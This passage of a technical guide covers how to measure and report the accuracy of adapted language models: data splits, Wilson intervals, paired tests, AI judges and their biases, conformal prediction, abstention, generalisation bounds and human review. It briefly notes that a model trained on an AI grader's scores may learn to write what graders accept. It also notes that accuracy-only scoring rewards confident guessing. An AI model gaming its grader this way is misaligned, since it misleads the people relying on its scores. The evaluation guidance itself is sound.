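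Related items should stay together when the data is split into training and test sets, and how to group them depends on what the team wants to claim about the model. If the model will handle new documents, all questions about the same document should go on the same side of the split. If it will serve new customers, the test data should come from customers who are absent from the training data. If it will do the same work next year, the team can train on older items and test on the most recent ones.

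The team should then search for test items that also appear in the training data. Exact matches, ignoring capitals and punctuation, are the easiest to find. Shi and colleagues found 698 of their 707 test questions in their pool of possible training questions, and removed them from the pool. The overlap is surprising because they report that staff wrote the test independently of the training questions.

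Reworded copies are harder to find. The usual method is to have a model convert each question into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and measure how closely two vectors point in the same direction, with 1 as the maximum. After the exact copies were removed, 458 of the 707 test questions still had a training question with a similarity of 0.90 or more. High similarity does not prove a leak, because two questions about the same rule can have different answers. Someone should therefore read a sample of the pairs. Reporting the score on the less similar questions separately also helps.

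The paper acknowledges that its test and training questions came from the same documents and that the result doesn't cover new documents. The result is still useful to a company whose staff will keep asking about the same documents.

The team should use the test set only once, after it has settled on the model, the instructions and the scoring rules. If it scores 20 versions on the same 400 test items, and each version is right 95% of the time with unrelated errors, the best will score about 97% by luck. The team should therefore use validation data to choose between versions. Shi and colleagues did this, and the gain from reinforcement learning was 12.1 points on the validation set and 11.5 on the final test, so their choices probably did not inflate the result much. If a team changes the model after seeing the final score, it needs new test items.

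### How precise a score is

A model that gets 380 of 400 items right has a measured accuracy of 95%, but another 400 items would give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval allows for this. If a team repeated the whole test many times, about 95% of the intervals it calculated would contain the true accuracy. The Wilson interval is a good choice for proportions:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

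where *p* is the measured share, *n* the number of items and *z* is 1.96. With *p* = 0.95 and *n* = 400, it runs from 92.4% to 96.7%. A customer who requires 95% accuracy can't be sure of getting it from this model. Halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many items.

The formula assumes that the items are independent, but questions about the same document tend to succeed or fail together. Shi and colleagues measured the effect of this by bootstrapping, which means drawing many random samples from the test results, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the score each time. When they drew individual questions, the interval for the gain from supervised fine-tuning was 23.2 to 31.5 points. When they drew whole documents, it widened to 19.7 to 34.2 points. The 707 questions therefore estimated the gain only about as precisely as 230 independent questions would have.

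If the reviewers find no errors in *n* outputs, the upper limit on the error rate is simpler to calculate. If the true error rate is *e*, the chance of *n* correct outputs in a row is (1 − *e*)^*n*. Setting this to 5% gives a limit of *e* ≈ 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So 300 outputs without an error support a rate below 1%, as in the earlier example of the insurer's claims, and 3,000 support a rate below 0.1%. If the reviewers find one error, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*.

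### A hallucination rate of 1 in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, which sells software that summarises hospital patients' records for staff, advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than 1 in 100,000. By the 3/*n* rule, supporting that claim would take about 300,000 summaries in which reviewers found no severe hallucination. At five minutes each, checking them would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work for one person. If reviewers notice only 80% of severe errors, the number of summaries rises to 375,000.

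The company did have enough summaries to check. It had announced that it had generated more than 5.4 million, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. At the advertised rate, no more than about 54 of those would contain a severe hallucination. But the summaries are evidence of accuracy only if people check a random sample. Counting complaints from hospital staff would not be enough, because busy staff may miss an error or not report it.

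After an investigation, the Texas attorney general concluded that Pieces' figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals. The attorney general's September 2024 press release does not give a corrected rate. Under the settlement, Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy correctly and to make sure hospital staff understand how far to rely on them. Healthcare Dive reported that the company denies wrongdoing and stands by its error rate, and that it paid no money in the settlement.

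Earlier, when it had produced a million summaries, Pieces Technologies claimed a severe hallucination rate below 0.1% and said that it guaranteed this by contract. Checking about 3,000 summaries and finding no severe hallucinations would support that figure. This would take roughly 250 hours, which a company could easily manage. The later claim was a hundred times stronger, so it needed a hundred times as much evidence.

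### Comparing two models on the same items

Suppose models A and B answer the same 400 items, and A gets 380 right and B gets 370. Their separate intervals, 92.4% to 96.7% and 89.5% to 94.7%, overlap, but the results may still show that one model is better. Items that both models got right or both got wrong don't help show which is better, so McNemar's test uses only the items that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models were equally good, each of these items would be as likely to favour A as B.

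If A alone was right on 12 items and B alone on 2, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about 1.3% of the time, so A is probably better. If A alone was right on 25 and B alone on 15, the chance is about 15%, so the evidence is weak. The total scores are the same in both cases, so a team has to keep the result for every item to tell the cases apart.

In the *Wnuan* test, reinforcement learning corrected 101 answers and made 20 correct ones wrong, a net gain of 81 answers, or 11.5 points. The interval for this gain is 8.5 to 14.4 points, and treating the two sets of answers as separate samples would widen it to about 7.9 to 15.0. A paired test compares two particular trained models, so it can't show that repeating the training would give the same gain.

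### A hospital test with 35 tasks

Bedi and colleagues also tested whether training on a few examples helps with hospital paperwork. They randomly set aside 35 of their 135 tasks and used the other 100 to fine-tune Qwen 3.5, an open-weight model with 27 billion parameters. A task counted as a success only if the model passed every check. The intervals here are Wilson intervals.

| Model | Tasks completed | Success rate | 95% interval |
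|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5, before training | 6 of 35 | 17.1% | 8.1% to 32.7% |
| Qwen 3.5, after training | 14 of 35 | 40.0% | 25.6% to 56.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, not fine-tuned | 9 of 35 | 25.7% | 14.2% to 42.1% |

The intervals for Qwen before and after training overlap, but the paired comparison gives a gain of 22.9 points with an interval of 8.6 to 37.1. That interval is consistent with training having fixed eight tasks and broken none. If training had no effect, eight changes would all go in the same direction less than 1% of the time (2 × 0.5⁸). So the training almost certainly helped on tasks of this kind, though the size of the gain is very uncertain.

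The 14.3-point lead over Claude is much less certain, with an interval from −2.9 to 31.4. The paper's introduction presents it as a win over the best closed model, but the appendix states that the difference in completed tasks is not statistically significant. If the two models' results kept differing on the same share of tasks, a test would need about 100 tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of this size.

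Claude also seems to have been at a disadvantage. The paper describes the models in this comparison as having no general guidance on using the hospital and insurer websites, although one table caption says they did. In a separate run on all 135 tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed 51.9% with such guidance and the same text version of each page. The two sets of tasks differ, so this doesn't prove that guidance would have worked better than training, but it does support trying better instructions first.

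Because the split was random, the training and test tasks used the same four simulated systems. The result supports a claim about new tasks in familiar systems, but not about another insurer's website. Testing whether the model works on an unfamiliar website would require keeping every task from one website out of the training data.

### When a model does the marking

Many teams have another AI model judge the outputs, because human review is slow and expensive. The judge may reject good outputs, which lowers the adapted model's score, or accept bad ones, which raises it. To measure how often each mistake happens, the team has people label a sample of outputs and compares their labels with the judge's verdicts.

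Suppose the judge passes 90% of all outputs, accepts 95% of the good ones and rejects 80% of the bad ones. The corrected share of good outputs is

(pass rate + bad rejected − 1) / (good accepted + bad rejected − 1) = (0.90 + 0.80 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.80 − 1) = 93.3%

Working forwards confirms this. The judge passes 95% of the 93.3% of outputs that are good, which is 88.7% of all outputs. It also passes 20% of the 6.7% that are bad, which is another 1.3%, for a total of 90%. The formula is the earlier correction for faulty labels, with separate error rates for good and bad outputs. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate that also allows for uncertainty about the judge's error rates.

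That uncertainty can make the judge pointless. If people have labelled 200 random outputs to measure the judge's errors, the team could estimate the model's accuracy as the share of those 200 that are good. Lee and colleagues work out when the corrected judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. If the judge is equally accurate on good and bad outputs, it must be right more than 85% of the time even in the most favourable case, in which half the outputs are good. For a model that is right 95% of the time, the judge must be right about 96% of the time. None of the seven judges they tested on votes from Chatbot Arena met the condition, although Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On an easier set of comparisons, the much weaker GPT-4.1 mini met it.

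Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, makes better use of the same labels. It starts from the human result and adjusts it using the judge's scores. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, writes a refined version as

estimate = human average + λ × (judge's average on all outputs − judge's average on the labelled outputs)

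Suppose people approve 94% of 200 random outputs. The judge passes 91% of those 200, but only 90% of 10,000 outputs from the same source. The labelled sample was apparently slightly easier than usual, so the estimate should be below 94%. With λ at 0.52, about the best value here, the estimate is 0.94 + 0.52 × (0.90 − 0.91), or 93.5%. The worse the judge is, the closer the best λ is to zero, and with a useless judge the estimate is just the human average.

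If the true rate is 93.3% and the judge has the error rates above, the approximate margins for 10,000 judged outputs and 200 human labels are:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | ±0.6 points, but around 90%, the wrong figure |
| Corrected judge's score | ±4.4 points |
| Human labels only | ±3.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±2.7 points |

In this example, adding the judge's scores improves the estimate as much as about 130 extra human labels would. The raw score has the smallest margin and is the only one whose interval misses the true rate. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) describes a growing number of studies that use prediction-powered inference to evaluate AI models. The basic method requires the labelled outputs to be a random sample of all outputs, so a team can't reuse labels it collected on unusually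 hard cases.

A team also cannot safely reuse labels from another model. Fiedler compared two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate, but the raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put it 12.7 points behind. Correcting both models' scores with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, because the judge was much less accurate at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, and its interval excluded the true gap.

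Training can change how a model writes, which can change how often an automatic judge is wrong. A team that compares a model before and after training therefore needs human labels for both versions. In the *Wnuan* study, an expert agreed with the automatic verdict on 133 of 147 answers (90.5%), but all 147 answers came from the model before reinforcement learning. The final model was later trained on another AI grader's scores and may have learned to write what such graders accept. Its score of 91.5% is therefore less certain than the published interval of 89.5% to 93.5% suggests.

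### How biased judges are

Judges also have biases that a single error rate doesn't show. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that models' choices between two answers often depended on which came first, and that they tended to choose longer answers. Of the judges it tested, only GPT-4 made the same choice in more than 60% of cases when the order was swapped.

Newer judges are better but not free of these faults. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured susceptibility to 12 biases and reported an overall rate of 35.2% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, compared with 10.2% to 12.3% for three models from 2025. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) also found that stronger judges had a weaker preference for position and length, but still had one. Asking one judge several times and taking a majority vote helped little when the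 judge kept making the same mistakes. Yang, Hou and Yang also warn that a new version of the judge can change a score even if the outputs stay the same. A team should therefore record the judge's exact version and rescore old outputs whenever it changes.

How often a model judge agrees with people depends heavily on the question. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2 matched the human preference in 68.3% of about 55,000 comparisons between chatbot answers. Some of the mismatches must arise because people themselves disagree about which answer is better. Bedi and colleagues asked the narrower question of whether a model's written note met a specific requirement. GPT-5.4 agreed with 112 of 120 human reviews (93.3%), and two people who reviewed the same item agreed just as often. A team that wants a reliable judge should therefore give it yes-or-no questions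 about facts. If the team needs an overall preference, it should at least show the judge each pair of answers in both orders.

### Failing groups behind a good average

A model that gets 380 of 400 test items right can still be unfit for use on one group of them. Suppose it gets 351 of 360 typed letters right (97.5%), but only 29 of 40 handwritten ones (72.5%). If older customers are more likely to write by hand, they are also more likely to get a bad decision.

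Qwen 3.5 without fine-tuning and Gemini 3.1 Pro completed similar shares of the 135 hospital tasks, 13.3% and 11.9%, but their results differed by type of task. Qwen completed 5 of the 15 orders for medical equipment, while Gemini completed none. Gemini did better on requests for insurers' approval, with 23.3% against 16.7%.

Small groups give imprecise results. For the 40 handwritten letters, the interval runs from 57% to 84%. The 3/*n* rule also works for successes, so Gemini's 0 out of 15 shows only that its success rate is probably below about 20%. A team that needs a reliable figure for a rare group has to collect more items from that group.

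Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a team checks eight groups for a change and accepts a 5% risk of error for each, it has about a 34% chance of finding at least one change that isn't real (1 − 0.95⁸). In the *Wnuan* test, all eight business areas improved after reinforcement learning, but only two of the gains remained statistically significant after Shi and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons. It is best to name the important groups, such as languages or customer types, before the test and to check any other pattern on new data.

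### What an accuracy statement should contain

A reader can judge an accuracy figure only if the statement includes:

- **The system:** the exact version of the model, its instructions and any documents or tools it used.
- **The definition of an error:** the unit, the treatment of partly correct answers and refusals, and the severity of the errors found.
- **The inputs:** where they came from (research abstracts, in the case of Workado's 98.3%), the dates they cover and how the team chose them.
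- **The separation from training:** how the team split the data, what it did about near-duplicates and how many times it used the test.
- **The counts and interval:** the number right, the total, and whether the interval allows for related items.
- **The marking:** who or what decided which outputs were right, and how accurate those labels are. For an AI judge, this means its error rates on good and bad outputs, the number of human labels behind them and whether the score is corrected.
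- **The groups:** results for each important group, with counts.
- **The comparison:** for a claim of improvement, the paired difference and its interval, with equally careful instructions for both models.

For the insurer's letters, such a statement might begin: "In November 2026, we tested version 3 once on 400 letters drawn at random from those that new customers sent in October. For 380 of them (95.0%; 95% interval 92.4% to 96.7%), it chose the category that two specialists had agreed on. It did so for 29 of the 40 handwritten letters (72.5%; 57% to 84%)."

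## What can be proved about errors

A confidence interval from a held-out test gives a proved limit on a model's error rate, provided the test items are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. Other theorems bound the error rate without a separate test, guarantee that a list of answers usually includes the right one, or control the error rate among the questions a model answers. Some theorems also prove that certain models must make errors.

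### Limits calculated from the training data

A generalisation bound is an upper limit on a model's error on new inputs, equal to the training error plus a penalty that grows with the amount the model could have memorised.

One way to measure that amount is compression. If the changes made by fine-tuning fit in a file of 10 bits, training could have produced at most 1,024 different models, and it is unlikely that any of them would do well on thousands of random examples by luck. If the file takes millions of bits, there are so many possible models that some would fit the examples by chance. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, use this bound, given here for an error rate:

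error on new inputs ≤ training error + √((*C* ln 2 + 2 ln *C* + ln(1/δ)) / 2*m*)

*C* is the compressed size in bits and *m* is the number of training examples. The bound holds with probability 1 − δ if the examples are independent draws from the same source as the future inputs, and if the team fixed the base model and the compression format without using the examples. The bound therefore does not apply if the examples were in the base model's pretraining data.

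Suppose a team fine-tunes a model on 10,000 examples, the changes to the model compress to 1,000 bits, and the training error is 5%. The penalty adds 18.8 percentage points to the training error, so with 95% confidence the error on new inputs is at most 23.8%. A held-out test of only 1,000 examples with the same 5% error would lower that limit to about 6.3%.

An ordinary adapter is far too big for this method. The rank-16 LoRA adapter described earlier has about 44 million numbers. Even if each number were stored in only 2 bits, the team would need about 3 billion examples to bring the penalty down to 10 points.

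### Bounds for real language models

In the 2023 study, Lotfi and colleagues proved the first non-trivial error bounds for large language models. They trained heavily compressed versions of GPT-2, which has 124 million weights, on web text. They proved that the best version's top guess for the next token would be wrong at most 96.41% of the time on new documents, compared with 99.99% for random guessing. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text. A normally trained GPT-2 predicted new text much better, with an average loss of 4.35 bits per token against 10.53, but it was too large for the bound to be useful.

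A year later, in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models*, Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues (2024) counted tokens instead of documents, which gave them a much larger *m*. They proved an upper bound on next-token error of 47.5% for a compressed Llama 2 model with 7 billion weights. The bound for the 70-billion version was 58.3%, because its larger file added a larger penalty. But the theorem covers only new continuations of contexts already in the data, and a customer's question is usually a new context. Next-token error is also a poor measure of accuracy, because it counts a synonym as a mistake.

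Fine-tuned models are easier to bound because only the changes need encoding. Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026), in *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, fine-tuned models that classify AI outputs as safe or unsafe. They used adapters so small that the changes to a model with 8 billion weights could fit in 80 bits. These are their results for a model with 1 billion weights:

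| Data | Training examples | Error on test data | Proved limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 20.4% | 39.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 16.4% | 29.7% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 28.7% | 31.6% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 21.3% | 22.6% |

The bounds are tight for the two large datasets and loose for the small ones. Ordinary LoRA had no useful bound on any of them, even with 300,000 examples, but its test error on BeaverTails was 2.1 to 6.7 points lower than that of the tiny adapters. A company that required a useful bound of this type would therefore have had to accept a less accurate model.

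Lamb and colleagues also compared their compression bounds with bounds from held-out examples. Holding out about 10% of the data gave a tighter bound on the two small collections, and 1% was enough on Aegis. The compression bound is most useful when a team has too few labelled examples to spare even that many.

Reinforcement learning against an automatic checker can have a similar guarantee. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained a model with 4 billion weights on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. They first trained a large adapter, then trained a tiny one to imitate it, which kept 84% to 97% of the accuracy. The final changes could be stored in 3,400 to 8,000 bits, and the proved accuracy was 6 to 11 points below the measured accuracy.

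That margin required between 439,000 and 2.5 million training questions, far more than most companies have. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on a sample of 4,096 questions, with 64 answers to each. Their formula for questions kept out of training would give a margin of about 2.4 points for a sample of that size.

Other theorems describe how the gap between training error and error on new data changes, without giving a usable figure for a particular model. For a form of LoRA with random factors, *Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (2025) proves that this gap grows roughly as √(rank / number of examples). If the rank doubles, keeping the gap the same therefore takes about twice as many examples.

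### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces a single answer with a set of answers that includes the right one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. Suppose an insurer's model assigns a probability to each category of claim. The insurer takes 500 labelled claims that it did not use in training, called calibration examples, and gives each a score of one minus the probability the model assigned to the correct category. A high score means the model gave the correct category a low probability.

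The team then sorts the scores and uses the 451st smallest as its threshold, because 0.9 × 501 is 450.9, which rounds up to 451. If that score is 0.85, the prediction set for a new claim contains every category to which the model assigns a probability of at least 0.15. If the model assigns 97% to theft, the set contains only theft. If it assigns 50% to a burst pipe, 30% to storm damage and 20% to wear, the set contains all three.

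If the new claim is interchangeable with the 500 old ones, its score is equally likely to fall in any of 501 positions when all the scores are sorted together. The set includes the right category if the new score is among the lowest 451, which happens with probability 451/501, or just over 90%. The proof assumes nothing about the model, so a bad model gets the same coverage as a good one, but its sets are larger and less useful.

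The 90% is an average over possible calibration samples and over inputs. With one particular sample of 500, the true coverage will usually be between about 87% and 93%. Coverage can also differ between types of input. If the sets include the right category for 95% of typed claims, which are four fifths of the total, and for 70% of handwritten ones, the overall coverage is still 90% (0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 70).

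Exact coverage for every kind of input is generally impossible with a finite sample, as *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes. The insurer can still calibrate typed and handwritten claims separately, which guarantees 90% coverage for each group but requires enough labelled examples of both. Even then, sets with only one category may be right less than 90% of the time, because the errors could be concentrated in those sets.

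### Prediction sets for free text

A model that writes text has no short list of categories to choose from, so the usual approach is to sample several answers and keep a set that probably includes at least one acceptable answer. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes methods that group answers by meaning, so "30 days" and "one month" can count as the same answer. Someone still has to choose an answer from the set, and even if one is acceptable, the others may all be false.

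Sampling also limits the coverage a team can promise. If 12% of questions have no correct answer among the sampled ones, no method of choosing from the samples can reach 90% coverage. *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees* (2026) estimates the lowest achievable risk and guarantees coverage only for risk targets above it.

For longer answers, a team can split the text into claims and delete those with low confidence. It uses labelled answers to set the confidence threshold so that, for example, 90% of edited answers contain no false claim. An answer with every claim deleted counts as a success, so the team should also report how much text remains. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026) adjusts this filtering to the difficulty of the prompt. The method keeps the average guarantee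 and makes coverage more even across prompts, but it doesn't guarantee coverage for each prompt.

Guarantees for single tokens can be much weaker when extended to a whole answer. *Conformal Prediction Sets for Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2025) constructs sets of possible next tokens and tries to keep them small, which is hard with a large vocabulary. If each set includes the right token 90% of the time and misses are independent, all 20 sets for a 20-token answer include the right token only about 12% of the time.

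All these methods need a definition of a correct answer. If an AI model labels the calibration answers, the guarantee covers agreement with that model, even where that model is wrong.

### Leaving uncertain questions unanswered

A company often needs a single answer and would rather have no answer than a wrong one. With controlled abstention, the model doesn't answer when its confidence is below a threshold. The threshold is set so that, with a stated probability, the error rate among the answered questions stays under a chosen limit. Confidence could be the probability the model assigns to its chosen category or the share of its repeated answers that agree.

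Suppose an insurer wants at most 5% errors among answered questions, with 95% confidence. It runs the model on 2,000 random labelled questions that it has not used before and calculates an upper limit on the error rate at each threshold:

| Minimum confidence | Answered | Wrong | Observed error rate | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 900 | 14 | 1.6% | 2.4% |
| 0.90 | 1,200 | 30 | 2.5% | 3.4% |
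| 0.80 | 1,500 | 57 | 3.8% | 4.7% |
| 0.70 | 1,700 | 85 | 5.0% | 6.0% |
| None | 2,000 | 160 | 8.0% | 9.1% |

The insurer should list the thresholds before looking at the results, test them from strictest to most lenient, and stop at the first whose upper limit exceeds 5%. It would then use the last threshold that passed, here 0.80. If it instead picked the best-looking threshold from a long list, it might choose one that had passed by luck. Testing in a fixed order limits this risk because the first threshold that is truly too lenient has at most a 5% chance of passing, and testing ends if it fails. Angelopoulos and colleagues developed the general method, called Learn then Test.

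The threshold leaves 500 questions unanswered, a quarter of the total. Without it, the model would have answered 397 of them correctly and 103 incorrectly, so the insurer gives up nearly four correct answers for each error it avoids. With a limit of 2.5%, only the strictest threshold passes, and 55% of questions go unanswered. In use, staff could answer the questions that the model does not.

The guarantee holds even if the model's confidence is a poor guide to accuracy, but the model then leaves more questions unanswered. As with conformal prediction, the guarantee limits only the average error rate.

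### Errors that some models must make

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) proved a lower bound on how often an idealised language model hallucinates. The bound applies to facts that a model can't work out from other facts, such as birthdays. If the model is calibrated, meaning that its probabilities match how often things occur, its hallucination rate must be close to or above the share of training facts that appear only once. *Innovation* (2026) points out that the basic version of the bound becomes vacuous if the training set is too large relative to the number of possible statements it leaves out. Kalai and Vempala removed that limit by adding an assumption about how probable the unseen facts are.

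Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to questions and to answers of "I don't know". They began with the easier task of telling valid answers from wrong ones, where half the examples are valid and half are random errors. Any language model can do this task if a program labels an answer valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. They proved that

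error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − (valid answers / wrong answers) − δ

The fraction is the largest number of valid answers to any question divided by the smallest number of wrong ones. δ measures miscalibration, which is the difference between how often the model's own answers exceed the probability threshold and how often the training answers do. A birthday question has two valid answers (the date and "I don't know") and 364 wrong ones. If the model misclassifies 10% of the examples, the rate at which it gives wrong dates must be at least 19.5% minus δ.

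For facts without a pattern, a second theorem gives a bound that holds with 99% probability:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2 / wrong answers − (35 + 6 ln *N*) / √*N* − δ

where *N* is the number of training examples and *s* the share of them whose question appears only once with an actual answer. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no errors and that each fact has only one wording. Kalai and colleagues summarise the result by saying that if 20% of birthday facts appear once, the model should get at least 20% wrong. That is accurate only for very large datasets. With *s* at 20% and δ at zero, the formula gives 18% for 100 million examples and 7.7% for a million. For 10,000 examples, a typical size for a company's fine-tuning set, the result is negative and the bound gives no information.

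The theorem therefore concerns pretraining much more than adaptation. Pretraining pushes δ towards zero, because a model with a large δ could reduce its loss just by rescaling its probabilities. Later training can make a model less calibrated, and then the bound no longer implies that it must hallucinate.

A system can avoid hallucination by declining to answer. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a program that answers questions using a fixed database and a calculator, and responds "I don't know" to everything else. OpenAI also writes in its summary of the research, *Why language models hallucinate*, that hallucinations are not inevitable because models can abstain. Claims that mathematics has proved hallucination unavoidable in every AI system are therefore wrong. However, a system that abstains gives up some correct answers, as the insurer's table shows.

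Retrieval can also prevent some of these errors, but not when the search fails and the model guesses, or when the model misreads the document or miscalculates. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* that retrieval and other remedies are effective, but note that the problem persists even in leading models.

### Why accuracy scores reward guessing

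Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist partly because of how developers score models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so a model that always guesses scores higher than an otherwise identical one that admits uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave only partial credit.

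They propose stating a confidence target *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. A model that is right with probability *p* then expects

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

points if it answers, which is more than zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a target of 90%, a wrong answer costs 9 points. A model that is 80% sure expects to lose a point by answering (0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1), so it should abstain.

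Guessing provably gives the best score on an accuracy-only test. This result does not prove that such tests cause the hallucinations in released models, though that is plausible when developers train and select models to do well on them. If a company's own grader gives zero for both wrong answers and "I don't know", reinforcement fine-tuning will also favour guesses.

### When the inputs change

The guarantees for conformal prediction and abstention require calibration examples and future inputs to be interchangeable. Suppose the share of handwritten claims rises from 20% to 60%, while coverage stays at 95% for typed claims and 70% for handwritten ones. Overall coverage falls from 90% to 80% (0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 70). The prediction sets look the same, so the insurer won't notice the drop unless it labels new claims.

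Weighted conformal prediction, which Tibshirani and colleagues introduced in 2019, can correct for a change in the mix of inputs. Each calibration example gets a weight equal to its type's new share divided by its old share, so handwritten claims get 3 (0.6 / 0.2) and typed ones get 0.5 (0.4 / 0.8). The team then sets the threshold so that about 90% of the total weight lies at or below it, with a small allowance for the new claim. This restores 90% average coverage if the weights are right, but it makes the threshold less precise, because the 500 weighted examples carry about as much information as 250 ordinary ones.

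Weighting fails if the right answer for a given input changes, for example because the insurer rewrites its policy. It also fails for a type of claim that is missing from the calibration set, since the set has no examples of it to give more weight to.

Adaptive conformal inference, proposed by Gibbs and Candès in 2021, makes no assumption about how the inputs change. After each case, the team updates the miss rate *a* that it uses to set the next threshold:

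new *a* = old *a* + γ × (0.10 − miss)

where "miss" is 1 if the set left out the right answer and 0 otherwise. With γ at 0.01, a miss lowers *a* by 0.009, which makes the next sets larger, and a success raises it by 0.001. Over 10,000 cases, the actual miss rate must end up within about 0.9 points of 10%, whatever the inputs. But the team has to learn the right answer to each case soon afterwards, and the guarantee is only for the long-run average. Coverage can be poor for weeks after a sudden change, with larger sets later making up for it.

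Generalisation bounds have no comparable correction. Lamb and colleagues note that changing the prompts, the instructions or the model being judged requires a new calculation. Zhu and colleagues give a bound for a new field, but it needs labelled questions from that field that were not used in training. The compression penalty then disappears from the formula, leaving an ordinary held-out test.

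## Human review and upkeep after release

Reviewers can correct errors that remain after training and testing, but they can also turn right answers into wrong ones. Suppose a model is wrong with probability *e*, and reviewers correct a share *c* of its wrong outputs and wrongly change a share *f* of its right ones. The final error rate is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

If 5% of outputs are wrong, and reviewers fix 70% of those but introduce errors into 1% of the correct ones, then in every 10,000 outputs they leave 150 errors and add 95. About 2.5% of outputs end up wrong, about half the original rate. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026), a theoretical study of how to pay reviewers, uses a formula that omits the errors reviewers introduce, which would give 1.5%.

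The second term matters most when the model is accurate. If the same reviewers check a model that is wrong only 1% of the time, they raise the error rate to 1.3%. Review lowers the error rate only if the model's own error rate is above *f*/(*c* + *f*), which is 1.4% here. Below that, review can still be worthwhile if the errors that reviewers catch are much more serious than the ones they introduce.

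A company can reduce both review work and wrong changes by sending people only the outputs in which the model has low confidence. Systems with similar accuracy can still need different amounts of review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two systems whose accuracy differed by 0.3 points. To reach the same reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's, probably because the second system's confidence was a better guide to its errors.

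### How often professionals accept errors

A catch rate of 70% is optimistic for some kinds of work. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* reports a simulation in which 20 US primary care doctors edited 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors, including one that dismissed a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug. Each error got past at least 13 doctors, and between seven and nine sent each faulty draft unedited. Only one doctor caught all four errors, yet 90% said they trusted the AI's performance.

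Omissions are hard to find even with the source document at hand. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study in which clinicians who had the source found 50.4% of omissions. Automatic checkers did no better in the paper's own tests. The two best methods flagged 25% and 37% of medical notes with a missing fact, and wrongly flagged 3% and 6% of complete notes. On real notes from three commercial products, the more sensitive method also flagged 44% of the notes in which earlier checks had found nothing wrong.

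Wrong advice can also mislead people who would have been right on their own. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly, right suggestion | Rated correctly, wrong suggestion |
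|---|---|---|
| Low | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| High | 82.3% | 45.5% |

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect with a stricter measure. They asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI about 7% of the time, but the AI still made them more accurate overall. Under time pressure, these reversals were no more frequent, but the experts relied more on the AI and their errors were larger.

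Training reviewers to evaluate AI output does not fully protect them from its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included evaluating AI output. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. Doctors who received recommendations without planted errors scored 84.9%, while those who received errors in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. Because only half the cases contained planted errors, the drop on those cases was presumably about twice the overall difference of 11.6 percentage points.

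### Explanations, warnings and rare errors

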